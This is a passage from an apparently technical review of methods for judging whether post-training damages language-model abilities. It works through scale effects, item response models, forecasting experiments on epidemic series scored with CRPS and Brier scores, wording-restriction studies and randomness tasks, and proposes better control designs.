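Floors and ceilings are the most familiar form of the scale problem. If the base model gets 99% on the control task, losing one logit lowers its score by less than 2 points, which is easy to miss. If it scores no better than guessing, as in Singh's programming tasks, its score has no room to fall. At exactly 0% or 100%, the log-odds are infinite, so changing the scale doesn't help, and the researcher needs items of a different difficulty. But as Wagenmakers and colleagues point out, avoiding the extremes doesn't solve the problem, because the curve may bend in the middle too.

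Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made a related argument about "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow. According to Meng and colleagues' summary, they concluded that the jumps come largely from nonlinear or all-or-nothing scores rather than from the models. Such scores can also exaggerate a loss after fine-tuning. Suppose a model's chance of getting each step of a calculation right falls from 98% to 95%, and one wrong step spoils the answer. Accuracy falls from 96% to 90% on two-step problems, but from 67% to 36% on twenty-step problems. The tuned model seems to be especially weak on long problems, although its accuracy per step has dropped by the same amount on both. Log-odds don't fully remove this interaction either, and the natural scale here is accuracy per step.

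### Checking one result on three scales

When nobody knows the right scale, a researcher can calculate the interaction on several. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, did this for embedding models trained to find restatements of a maths problem. They trained two copies of the same model, changing only the training data. The first copy learned from restatements that a language model wrote with the benchmark's own published prompt, and the second from restatements that a computer algebra system had verified. On the benchmark's easy tier, the first copy ranked the correct document at the top for 62.38% of queries and the second for 17.05%. On real duplicates, where people had printed the same problem in two languages, the figures were 66.26% and 56.52%. The first copy's lead shrank from 45.33 points to 9.74.

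| Scale | Benchmark lead minus lead on real duplicates | Share of the benchmark lead that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 35.59 | 78.5% |
| Log-odds | 1.676 | 80.3% |
| Error reduction | 0.328 | 60.0% |

*Error reduction* is the share of the second copy's errors that the first copy avoids. It is about 55% on the benchmark and 22% on the real duplicates. Most of the benchmark lead disappears on the real duplicates, whichever of the three scales is used.

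On the benchmark's medium tier, the choice of scale changes how the lead compares with the one on real duplicates. The two copies scored 8.84% and 3.14% on this tier, a lead of 5.70 points. This is smaller than the 9.74-point lead on real duplicates, and Habibullah and colleagues conclude that the comparison shows no inflation on this tier. But the benchmark lead is larger in log-odds, because the first copy's odds of success were three times the second's on the medium tier and only one and a half times on the real duplicates. Both medium-tier scores are near the floor, where a difference of a few points is a large difference in log-odds.

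They also trained a model on language-model restatements from an unrelated prompt. The copy trained with the benchmark's own prompt beat this model by about 15 points on the easy tier and trailed it by about 12 on the real duplicates. Both 95% intervals exclude zero, so this is a crossover, which no change of scale can remove.

### Testing whether some items are harder than ability predicts

Item response theory also provides a direct test for condition-specific damage. *Differential item functioning* means that an item is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. Exam designers look for it when they suspect that a question is unfair to some students. For fine-tuning, the groups are base and tuned models, and the researcher adds one term to the Rasch model:

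$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\theta_m-b_i+\delta\cdot\text{tuned}_m\cdot\text{target}_i$$

Here θ_m is the ability of model *m* and *b_i* is the difficulty of item *i*. Of the last two factors, the first is 1 for tuned models and the second is 1 for target items, and each is 0 otherwise. A general loss lowers θ_m. The interaction in log-odds is δ, and a negative value means the target items are harder for tuned models than expected from the models' overall ability. The researcher should estimate θ_m from the non-target items only, because poor results on the target items would otherwise lower the ability estimate and hide part of the effect.

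Meng and colleagues used this method to compare models released before and after September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-preview began a wave of models trained to reason at length. They tested whether the newer models had improved especially on hard tasks, and in METR's data they seemed to have. The table shows how fast success rates rose in each period, in points per year, and the rate a Rasch model predicts for the later period if a single ability rises with no additional change specific to hard tasks.

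| Time a person needs | Before | After | After, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 |

The fastest progress shifted from tasks that take a few minutes to tasks that take up to an hour, and the Rasch model predicts the same peak. Scores on short tasks had reached the ceiling, while scores on longer ones had risen from the floor to the steep part of the curve. Meng and colleagues conclude that a general gain explains most of the shift. But the model predicts the direction of the shift better than the rates of progress. Its largest error is on tasks of one to four minutes, where progress was 14 points a year slower than predicted. On the hardest tasks, progress was 8 points a year faster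 than predicted.

These data can't show whether the extra progress on the hardest tasks comes from the models. METR runs models inside a *scaffold*, software that lets them use tools over many steps, and the newer models nearly always had newer scaffolds. Meng and colleagues therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems for which models write code directly. They had results for 66 models on 1,055 problems, 350 of them hard. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems, fixed it at that value, and then fitted the hard problems with

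$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\alpha\,\theta_m+c_i+\delta\cdot\text{new}_m$$

where *c_i* is the easiness of problem *i*, new_m is 1 for the newer models, and α is how strongly success on hard problems depends on ability. The newer models are also generally more able, so a large α and a positive δ would both raise their scores on hard problems, and the data couldn't separate the two reliably. The team instead set α to several values and estimated δ for each.

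| α | δ (logits) |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | +1.35 |
| 0.83 (their best estimate of α) | +0.74 |
| 1.00 (same dependence as for easier problems) | +0.40 |

They take +0.40 as their main result because it is the most cautious of the three. It corresponds to a rise in the success rate on hard problems from about 18% to 25%, beyond what the general gain in ability predicts. The effect would disappear if α were about 1.22.

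The 95% interval for this result runs from +0.16 to +0.67 when they resample problems. When they resample whole families of models, such as all of OpenAI's, it runs from −0.25 to +0.73 before a small correction for bias. Leaving out OpenAI's models lowers the uncorrected estimate from +0.45 to +0.15. They also acknowledge trying many versions of the analysis before settling on this one. The extra gain on hard problems is therefore plausible for the models they tested, but the evidence that it extends to other developers' models is weak. The gain also can't be attributed to post-training, because the newer models differ from the older ones in size, pretraining and computation per answer.

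Researchers with several matched pairs of base and tuned models could avoid the trouble with α if the base models cover a wide enough range of ability. They can estimate α from the base models alone, then keep it fixed while estimating δ for the tuned versions. Without that step, they could mistake hard items that depend unusually strongly on ability for items that fine-tuning has specifically damaged.

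## A control task that differs in its data: forecasting growth that breaks

A control task can share its prompt and scoring with the target task and differ only in its data. Merrill and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute, built such a pair of tasks from series of numbers. The target series grow faster and faster until they reach a *break*, the point at which growth stops and the numbers fall. The control series grow in a straight line. They tested first a large panel of released models and then matched base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1. In the Llama experiment, post-training made forecasts far worse on the target series but hardly any worse on the control. The two kinds of series differ in more than one way, so it is hard to tell which difference was responsible.

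### How the epidemic series work

The target series come from the SIR model, a standard simulation of an epidemic. It divides a population of *N* people into those who are susceptible to infection (*S*), infected (*I*) or recovered (*R*). Each day the simulation calculates

$$\text{new infections}=\beta\frac{S\,I}{N},\qquad \text{recoveries}=\gamma I$$

and moves that many people from *S* to *I* and from *I* to *R*. Here β sets how fast the infection spreads, and γ is the share of infected people who recover each day. At first almost everyone is susceptible, so the number of infected people multiplies by about 1 + β − γ every day. Growth slows as the supply of susceptible people runs out. Each simulation also includes a public-health intervention that cuts β by 30% to 70% on some day between 70 and 149. The language model sees the daily new infections for the first 60 days, with some random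 noise, and forecasts up to 210 days beyond that.

Merrill and colleagues drew the settings for each series at random, with populations of 100,000 to 1 million and β between 1.5 and 4 times γ. They describe the first 60 days as the rising phase, but their published ranges imply that some epidemics peak sooner. At the highest values (β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2), infections grow by 60% a day, and in a population of 100,000 they peak about three weeks after the outbreak begins. Every outbreak begins by day 29, so these epidemics are already declining when the forecast starts, and the model's input already includes the break it would otherwise have to predict.

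### Two ways to score a forecast

A forecast of this kind assigns probabilities to a range of possible values. The *Brier score* evaluates it at a single threshold. When the forecast gives a probability *p* that cases will exceed 1,000, the score is (*p* − 1)² if they do and *p*² if they don't. Scores range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) uses the whole forecast:

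$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-\mathbf{1}[x\ge y]\right)^2dx$$

Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most *x*, *y* is the actual value, and the term in bold is 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. The expression inside the integral is the Brier score for threshold *x*, so CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every threshold. Lower scores are again better, but there is no upper limit. If the forecast is a single number, CRPS is the distance between that number and *y*.

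The Brier score and the CRPS can rank forecasts differently. Suppose the actual number of cases is 100. Forecast A gave a 60% chance of 100 cases and a 40% chance of 2,000. Forecast B gave a 70% chance of 100 cases and a 30% chance of 1 million. At a threshold of 1,000, B has the better Brier score (0.09 against 0.16) because it gave less probability to the wrong side of the threshold. But B has the worse CRPS (about 90,000 against 304) because its wrong guess was much further from 100.

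### Stronger models did worse on epidemics

For the panel, Merrill and colleagues asked each model to forecast the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the outcome. They took each model's general ability from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They then computed Spearman's ρ, a rank correlation, between ability and forecast accuracy. A positive ρ means that stronger models tended to forecast better.

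On 50 simulated epidemics, ρ was −0.62 across 27 models, with a 95% interval from −0.83 to −0.26. The stronger models tended to project the growth further upward, so their highest values lay far above the outcome once cases fell. The control series grow in a straight line, drop suddenly and then resume the same trend. On these, ρ was +0.61 across 30 models (0.30 to 0.82), and it was +0.70 when the drop was permanent. A sudden drop alone is therefore not enough to make stronger models do worse. One passage in the paper's appendix describes the correlation for the linear control as null rather than positive, but either result differs from the negative correlation on the epidemics.

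The researchers repeated the test on real data, giving the models only the numbers.

| Data | ρ |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |
| Influenza, recent US surveillance | +0.14 |
| Influenza, explosive US epidemics of 1919–1951 | +0.22 |

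They picked the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew the growth had broken, so those results don't show how often models fail this way in ordinary use. The measles result is better evidence of that because it covers all 1,339 state-season combinations with enough data, whether the season was severe or mild. Two weeks ahead, when cases were mostly still rising, stronger models forecast measles better (ρ = +0.64).

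Influenza did not show the effect. The correlation for the historical epidemics is based on only seven models, too few to rule out much, but the recent data cover 27. A rough 95% interval for the correlation in the recent data runs from −0.25 to +0.5, so an effect as large as the one for measles is unlikely. Merrill and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect doesn't come from disease data in general. Before testing either disease, they had specified the trigger as faster-than-linear growth with a risk of a break. But flu seasons also grow and break. The researchers explain the missing effect by noting that the median overshoot was only threefold even in the most explosive flu epidemics. That is plausible, but it adds a condition about size that their original trigger did not include.

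Naming the country and start date of the COVID-19 series in the prompt changed ρ from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the country and period of a hyperinflation made no difference, although four models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions about these episodes. Therefore, only some of the panel's failures depend on withholding information that a real forecaster would have.

### The ranking reverses under the Brier score

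Researchers first noticed the pattern in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a benchmark based on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations compete. A model reads a report on a simulated world at turn 60 and forecasts, for example, how much money a civilization will have at turn 240. For the same quantities, some questions ask whether the value will pass a threshold, scored with the Brier score, and others ask for the value itself, scored with CRPS. The benchmark also includes questions about turn 60, which a model can answer from the report. All nine models in the main comparison answered these almost perfectly, so misreading the report can't explain much of their error on later turns.

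At the longest horizon, Merrill and colleagues found a ρ of −0.42 with CRPS and +0.45 on the yes-or-no questions. To rule out the question format as the cause, they also calculated Brier scores from the forecasts they had scored with CRPS, using the median outcome across 55 worlds as the threshold. For the four quantities that often fall during a game, such as territory and money, ρ was +0.50 with Brier scores and −0.51 with CRPS.

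On the measles data at 16 weeks, the Brier score favored stronger models at every threshold tried, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the actual outcomes, with ρ between +0.28 and +0.55. Under CRPS, ρ was −0.40. Since CRPS adds up the Brier scores over all thresholds, most of the stronger models' disadvantage must come from thresholds above the 90th percentile, where they sometimes predicted far more cases than ever occurred.

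The stronger models were better calibrated at the upper end of the 16-week measles forecasts, so it is too simple to call them worse calibrated. A model's 90% value should exceed the outcome nine times out of ten. Here it did so only 21% of the time on average, so the models usually predicted too few cases. The stronger models came closer to 90% by raising the upper end of the forecast, but a few vast overestimates outweighed this improvement in the average CRPS. Whether the stronger models are better forecasters depends on how much such overestimates would harm the person using the forecast.

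### Why the panel can't implicate post-training

The panel contains only released, post-trained models, so there are no base scores to compare with the tuned ones. The stronger models also tend to be newer, and they differ from the weaker ones in size, pretraining data and developer.

Merrill and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at ten OpenAI models alone, for which ρ was −0.80 on the strategy game. They argue that post-training stays roughly constant within one developer's models, so only ability varies. But these ten range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1 and include models trained to reason at length, such as o3, so their post-training must have changed a great deal. And if it had stayed constant, the result would suggest that something other than post-training explains the trend.

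An earlier study, *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), compared base models with tuned ones. Its method, LLMTime, writes a series as a string of digits and lets the model continue it. Gruver and colleagues tested it on eight real series, including monthly airline passengers. The chat versions of LLaMA-2 typically had higher, meaning worse, CRPS than their base versions. GPT-4 also did worse than GPT-3, which Gruver and colleagues attribute partly to RLHF. The GPT comparison is much weaker evidence, because the two models split numbers into tokens differently and needed different settings. The study also didn't separate the series by type of growth, so it couldn't show when chat training hurts.

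### The Llama-3.1 experiment

Merrill and colleagues tested the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1 at both 70 and 405 billion parameters. They stored all four models at the same reduced numerical precision so that rounding would affect them alike. Each model forecast the same 100 new epidemics and the same 100 linear series. These linear series keep growing, without the drop that the panel's control had.

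The prompt was the history, 60 numbers separated by spaces, with no instructions or chat template. Each model wrote ten continuations per series at a temperature of 0.8, and the researchers calculated CRPS from the ten values at each of steps 16, 90 and 210. They chose this prompt format because base models don't reliably follow a chat template or produce the structured answers the researchers had asked the panel for.

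The table gives results at step 210. The trimmed mean leaves out the tenth of the series with the highest errors and the tenth with the lowest. Each ratio is the tuned model's error divided by the base model's.

| Series | Model size | Trimmed mean, base | Trimmed mean, tuned | Ratio of trimmed means | Ratio of medians | Series at least 10 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 70B | 3,100 | 1.1 × 10⁶ | 360 | 1.19 | 41% |
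| | 405B | 67,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.3 × 10¹¹ | 33.9 | 63% |
| Linear | 70B | 6.04 | 7.25 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 0% |
| | 405B | 5.77 | 5.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

Post-training significantly raised the error on epidemics at both sizes. Part of the problem existed before post-training, since the 405B base model's trimmed mean error was already 22 times that of the 70B base model. On the linear series, the paper's text describes the effect as null at both sizes, but its table shows a statistically significant 20% rise at 70B, though this is tiny compared with the epidemic result.

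The damage grew with the forecast horizon. These are the ratios for the epidemics.

| Model size | Measure | Step 16 | Step 90 | Step 210 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Ratio of trimmed means | 1.0 | 13 | 360 |
| | Ratio of medians | 0.80 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| | Series at least 10 times worse | 0% | 27% | 41% |
| 405B | Ratio of trimmed means | 1.4 | 3,100 | 5.3 × 10¹¹ |
| | Ratio of medians | 1.01 | 17 | 33.9 |
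| | Series at least 10 times worse | 0% | 51% | 63% |

At step 16 the researchers found no clear interaction between size and post-training (p = 0.055). Any effect there was far smaller than the effects at later steps.

### What the averages reveal

The ordinary mean is nearly useless here, except as a sign that some outputs went badly wrong. For the tuned 405B model on epidemics it is 3.9 × 10⁵⁴, in simulations with at most a million people, and a few series produce almost all of that figure. Starting from 100,000 cases a day, a forecast would have to grow by about 70% at every one of the 210 steps to reach 10⁵⁴. The fastest simulated epidemic grows by 60% a day at its peak rate, so the worst outputs did more than continue the trend. A formatting fault is another possible explanation. The software that parsed the outputs picked out anything that looked like a number, so if a model left out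 the spaces, several values would count as one huge value. Reading the worst outputs would show whether this happened.

The trimmed mean drops the ten worst series for each model, but it can still depend heavily on the worst of those that remain. A ratio of 5.3 × 10¹¹ means that some of the tuned model's remaining errors were extremely large, not that its typical forecast became that much worse.

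The median error does not depend on how bad the worst cases are. For the 70B model it rose by only 19%, and Merrill and colleagues conclude that its post-training spared the typical series. However, the 1.19 is the ratio of the two models' median errors, which can come from different epidemics, and not the median of the changes on individual series. With 41% of series at least ten times worse, the typical change could be well above 19%. The median of the 100 paired ratios would measure that change directly.

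The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare base and tuned errors at each size. Testing whether post-training did more damage at 405B than at 70B was harder, because differences in raw errors can mislead. If post-training raised the 70B model's error on one epidemic from 100 to 100,000 and the 405B model's from 1,000 to 1 million, both errors would grow a thousandfold, but the larger model's would rise by about 900,000 more. Subtracting raw errors would suggest extra damage at 405B on almost any series where the larger model's errors are bigger to begin with. The researchers therefore repeated the test on the logarithms of the errors, where equal ratios count as equal changes, and the extra damage at 405B was still significant at steps 90 and 210.

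That test compares two model sizes on the same kind of series. The paper does not formally test the difference between epidemics and linear series, which matters more for the claim about the trigger. At 70B, forecasts became at least ten times worse for 41 of 100 epidemics and for none of the 100 linear series. Chance would produce such a difference less than once in a trillion tries, so a formal test is hardly needed, but how to interpret the difference is uncertain.

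### What else differs between the two tasks

Combining the shape of the growth with whether it breaks gives four kinds of series. The study used three of them, and only two with the Llama checkpoints.

| | Growth continues | Growth breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear growth | Llama experiment | Panel |
| Fast growth | Not tested | Panel and Llama experiment |

In the Llama experiment, the epidemics have both fast growth and a break, and the linear series have neither, so the results can't show which feature made the tuned models worse. The panel's linear series do include a drop, but they show how forecasts vary with general ability, not how post-training changes them. A reasonable guess is that the Llama models would have handled the drop too, but nobody has tested this.

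The more important omission is series in which fast growth continues. Merrill and colleagues left these out because their explanation requires both fast growth and a break, so they expected no effect. But if tuned models recognize exponential growth and commit to it more boldly, as the proposed mechanism holds, they should beat their base models when the growth continues. If the tuned models do worse there too, boldness is the wrong explanation, and post-training may have damaged their ability to continue a series of large and rapidly changing numbers. Step 16 provides slight evidence, because some epidemics are still growing then. The tuned 70B model's median error was 20% lower than its base model's, but the tuned 405B model showed no such advantage.

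There is also a problem of scale. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, show that with exponential growth, overestimating the growth rate costs more than underestimating it by the same amount. If two forecasts miss the true rate by ε per day in opposite directions, then after *t* days

$$\frac{\text{error of the low forecast}}{\text{error of the high forecast}}=e^{-\epsilon t}$$

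With ε = 0.02 and *t* = 210, the high forecast's error is 67 times as large as the low forecast's. On a linear series, overestimating and underestimating the slope by the same amount produce equal errors. Suppose post-training only made the models' estimates of the trend a little more erratic, without making them bolder. Errors on the epidemics would grow sharply, because every overestimate compounds for 210 days, while errors on the linear series would barely change. These results would look much like those Merrill and colleagues found.

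Bosse and colleagues recommend converting both forecasts and outcomes to logarithms before calculating CRPS, and reporting the result alongside the usual CRPS. For a single-number forecast, the new score is the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the number of days, so it penalizes overestimates and underestimates of that rate equally. When they rescored seven models' COVID-19 forecasts for Europe this way, the overall rankings changed, partly because missed peaks counted for less.

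Merrill and colleagues instead took logarithms of the CRPS values after scoring. That works for checking whether damage multiplies with model size, but it doesn't remove the asymmetry between high and low forecasts. If researchers use it to rank models, it can also reward overconfident forecasts, which came out best in a simulation by Bosse and colleagues. Researchers could rescore the existing Llama continuations on the log scale without running the models again. With errors of 10¹⁶, some penalty at 405B would probably remain, but the 70B result is harder to predict.

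### Whether the bare prompt is fair

Merrill and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. The comparison combines all of Meta's post-training steps, because Meta doesn't release the checkpoints in between. The paper's tables label the effect "RLHF", but they say this is only shorthand. They also say their results don't establish the same interaction when models give structured forecasts, as the panel did.

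The choice of prompt could matter a lot. *Context is Key* (2024) tested language models on forecasting tasks that combine a series with a written description of the situation. Some models continued the numbers after reading the description. Tuned models also received a direct request for a forecast in a fixed format. The score is a version of CRPS scaled for each task, and lower is better.

| Model | Base, continuation | Tuned, continuation | Tuned, direct request |
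|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.236 | 0.539 | 0.286 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.262 | 0.264 | 0.523 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.910 | 1.974 | 0.290 |

With a continuation prompt, tuning more than doubled the Llama model's error. Switching the tuned version to a direct request removed over four fifths of that gap. The same switch took the tuned Qwen model from twice the base model's error to less than a third of it. It didn't help Mixtral, whose tuned version matched the base model with continuation but did much worse when asked directly.

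These results show that a large penalty under numeric continuation can be mostly a penalty for that format, though they come from an earlier Llama generation and from tasks that don't single out fast growth. The researchers also capped the score for forecasts that missed by a huge margin, so a few extreme outputs couldn't dominate the average as they did in the Llama-3.1 experiment. If the format were simply bad for tuned models, we would expect it to hurt on linear series too, but the tuned 405B model had no trouble with those. The format could still matter more on epidemics, where the numbers gain digits as they grow. Gruver and colleagues rescaled each series to keep the numbers short and made sure the model saw some examples of the number of digits changing, whereas Merrill and colleagues used the raw values.

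### A design that would settle it

A full experiment would include all four kinds of series. For each growth shape, the researcher can give the model one history and score its forecast against two futures, one in which growth continues and one in which it breaks. Both futures follow the same history, so one set of forecasts is enough. The SIR model would need a slower growth rate, because an epidemic growing at 20% a day soon runs out of people to infect. Growth of 2% a day multiplies the count by 64 over 210 days, which a large enough population could sustain.

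Let *D* be the change in error, on the log scale, that a training step causes for one kind of series. The interaction that matches the claim about fast growth and breaks is

$$(D_{\text{fast, break}}-D_{\text{fast, continue}})-(D_{\text{linear, break}}-D_{\text{linear, continue}})$$

It is positive if a break adds more to the harm from training after fast growth than after slow growth. The separate values of *D* are just as informative, because the possible explanations predict different patterns in them.

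| Explanation | Fast, continues | Fast, breaks | Linear, breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model commits more boldly to fast growth | Better | Worse | Little change |
| Tuned model commits more firmly to any trend | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Tuned model handles large, changing numbers badly | Worse | Worse | Little change |

Every checkpoint should forecast each history with at least two prompts, a bare continuation and a request for a structured forecast. If the tuned model's disadvantage on epidemics whose growth breaks disappears with the structured request, the training didn't remove the ability to forecast them. Running both prompts with raw and rescaled numbers would show whether long numbers are the problem. Finding the responsible training step would require checkpoints from successive stages of training, such as Tulu-3's. The researchers should also report Brier scores, because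 the Llama results so far include only CRPS. The panel's ranking reversed between the two scores, so post-training may even have improved the models' forecasts at ordinary thresholds.

The experiment also needs a realistic proportion of breaks. Growth always ends in the simulated epidemics, which gives cautious forecasts an advantage at long horizons. If growth continued in most cases, a bolder model might have the lower average error. Lee and colleagues propose running the same starting world many times with different random events and scoring the forecast against how often each outcome occurs. Doing this with the epidemics would show whether a tuned model's high forecasts overstate the probability of continued growth, or get it right and score worse only because every test series breaks.

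## The same control with opposite verdicts: failures that tuning causes and failures it inherits

Merrill and colleagues could link the bad epidemic forecasts to post-training because Llama's base models made much smaller errors on the same series. If the base model fails just as badly as the tuned model, the tuned model probably inherited the failure from pretraining. Either conclusion can be wrong, though. A base model may seem to avoid a problem only because it didn't follow the instruction that triggers it, and the two versions may seem equally bad only because almost every model scores low on the test.

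### Banning commas

In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested how small restrictions on wording affect a model's answers. They wrote 40 requests, such as explaining how vaccines work, and added one of eight restrictions to each, for example a ban on commas, on bullet points or on the word "the". Tuned models often gave much shorter answers. The tuned Qwen2.5-7B explained vaccines in 402 words and seven numbered steps without a restriction, but in a single paragraph of 55 words when "the" was banned.

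The team measured the loss by having GPT-4o compare the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side and rate the comprehensiveness of each from 1 to 10. Ratings fell for all seven tuned models. The team also tested the base versions of three of them. The table shows the average ratings over 320 pairs of answers per model.

| Model | Version | Unrestricted | Restricted | Change | Unrestricted answer preferred |
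|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 6.36 | 5.88 | −7.5% | 55% |
| | Tuned | 8.89 | 6.59 | −25.9% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 5.82 | 6.23 | +7.1% | 45% |
| | Tuned | 8.97 | 4.66 | −48.1% | 99.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 6.01 | 5.33 | −11.2% | 59% |
| | Tuned | 8.28 | 6.84 | −17.4% | 78.1% |

The tuned version lost more in all three pairs, although the difference for Mistral is small. The difficulty of writing under a restriction doesn't explain these losses well. An explanation rarely needs a semicolon, but a ban on semicolons lowered the tuned Llama's rating by 26% and the tuned Qwen's by 42%. The team also let the tuned models write freely and then rewrite the answer without commas or without "the". The rewritten answers kept 59% to 96% of the original length, compared with 13% to 52% when the models had the restriction from the start. The tuned models could therefore write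 much longer answers under the same restrictions.

The base models started 2 to 3 points lower than the tuned ones, which changes what the percentages mean. The tuned Llama was 2.5 points ahead of its base version without restrictions and 0.7 points ahead with them. Mistral's lead shrank from 2.3 points to 1.5. For these two models, the restrictions removed part of the benefit of tuning. Only Qwen's tuned version fell behind its base version, going from 3.2 points ahead to 1.6 behind, so tuning made its restricted answers worse.

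These differences are approximate because GPT-4o never rated a base answer next to a tuned one, and a rating can depend on the answer beside it. When GPT-4o-mini rated the tuned Llama's answers one at a time, the restrictions lowered the ratings by 3.5%, compared with 23.4% when it rated answers side by side. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that separate ratings miss most of the loss. They may be right, but a short answer may also look worse than it is next to a long one.

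The judge's instructions also favor long answers. They define comprehensiveness partly by examples, important details, edge cases and structured explanation, and a 55-word paragraph has little room for these. The team checked the ratings only for tuned models. Ten people with scientific or technical training compared the answers without knowing which were restricted, and they gave the restricted ones comprehensiveness ratings 17% to 47% lower. They also rated the restricted answers as less correct, less readable and even less concise, so a general preference for the fuller answer may have influenced every rating.

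For the second check, GPT-4o listed the factual claims in each unrestricted answer and found only 49.8% of them in the restricted one. But two unrestricted answers to the same question would not make exactly the same claims. When Mistral had to avoid bullet points, its answers were about 5% longer than the unrestricted ones and GPT-4o rated them only 2.8% less comprehensive, yet they contained 59% of the original claims. Much of the missing half may therefore be ordinary variation between answers. The team had sampled three answers per prompt, so comparing two unrestricted answers to the same prompt would measure this variation.

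The strongest remaining alternative explanation is that the base models did not follow the restrictions. Automated checks found that the tuned Llama and Qwen followed them in about 94% and 96% of answers, but the paper gives no such figures for the base models. If a base model keeps using commas, it writes the same kind of answer in both conditions, and a judge will prefer each about half the time. The base models' results of 45% to 59% are close to that. In that case, tuning may have taught the models to follow the restriction rather than made them fragile when they follow it. Researchers could test this by blocking the banned tokens during sampling, which would force both versions to comply.

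The paper also compares the tuned models with base models using their internal activity. The team trained *linear probes*, simple statistical models, to predict the length of an answer from the network's activations just before it starts writing. The best probes explained 51% to 94% of the variation in length for five tuned models. For the base versions of Llama and Qwen, the predictions were worse than always guessing the average length. The team takes this to confirm that tuning introduced the problem, but the probes had 120 prompts for each tuned model and only 30 for each base model. A probe with thousands of inputs and 30 examples can easily miss a real relationship. Training the tuned models' probes on 30 prompts as well would show whether the difference remains.

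### Tasks that reward unpredictability

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) uses tasks on which a good answer should be hard to predict. Base models consistently did better than tuned models at generating random numbers, playing rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, and writing creatively. The tuned models favored the number 7, became almost fully predictable at some points in the games, and tended to write pleasantly rather than originally.

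Post-training reduced the variety of outputs in the Olmo 3 models too. Whether less variety is a loss depends on the task. A maths problem usually has one correct answer, so a model should put nearly all its probability on it. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit any uneven mix of moves. If a model plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, an opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of games and loses 20%, for a net gain of 0.3 wins per game. Against a model that plays each move a third of the time, no strategy gains anything on average.

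Similarly, in a simple version of hide-and-seek with five hiding places, a seeker who knows the hider's habits looks first in the place the hider uses most. This succeeds 20% of the time against a hider who chooses evenly and 80% of the time against one who uses a single place in 80% of games. But predictability does no harm if the opponent doesn't notice it. An opponent who plays rock-paper-scissors at random breaks even on average against any player, including one who always plays rock. The size of a tuning penalty in these games therefore depends on the opponent as well as the model.

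With random numbers, whether the model has failed depends on how many answers the researcher looks at. If someone asks once for a number from 1 to 10, 7 is a good reply. The problem appears only when many requests produce 7 far more than a tenth of the time, so a benchmark that marks each answer separately would not detect it. In creative writing, it depends on what the reader wants. Base models would score higher for originality, and tuned models would probably score higher for pleasantness. Creative writing is therefore the weakest of the cases as evidence of a lost ability.

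Another possible explanation is that base models vary their outputs on everything and happen to do well where variation helps. To check, a researcher could add a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent always plays rock and the model knows it, so the best move is always paper. If the base model kept varying its moves while the tuned model played paper, the tuned model would now do better than the base model. Tuning would have made the model better at games with a single best move but worse at games that reward variation.

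West and Potts found some evidence for such a trade-off, since models that scored better on common benchmarks tended to do worse on the tasks in their study. But this is a correlation across models. One part of heavy post-training may raise benchmark scores while another part narrows the outputs. In that case, a developer could keep the first effect and avoid the second.

### Lists that are wrong before tuning

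Language models increasingly write the answer keys and tests that developers use to grade other models. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one skill this requires: listing every acceptable answer. In one experiment, they gave models 15 words and a rule, such as containing a double letter, and asked for all the words that satisfied it. Qwen2.5 models were much better at judging whether a single word satisfied the rule than at listing all the words that did.

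Those models were all tuned, so the team considered whether post-training, which rewards short, decisive answers, had taught them to end their lists too early. They compared the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 240 lists, using the same plain-text prompt with three solved examples. They also tested the instruct version with its own chat template. F1 here measures how closely the model's list matches the correct one. The correct lists averaged 4.89 words.

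| Version | Prompt | F1 for listing | F1 for judging | Words listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Plain text | 0.384 | 0.521 | 8.50 |
| Tuned | Plain text | 0.382 | 0.499 | 6.78 |
| Tuned | Chat template | 0.417 | 0.516 | 5.49 |

The base and tuned models listed equally well with the same prompt, and the gap between judging and listing was slightly larger in the base model (0.138 against 0.117). The tuned model listed more words on average than there were correct answers, the opposite of what we would expect if it were stopping early. It did best with its own template, so the plain prompt was not hiding a tuning penalty. Chen and colleagues conclude that the listing problem existed before instruction tuning.

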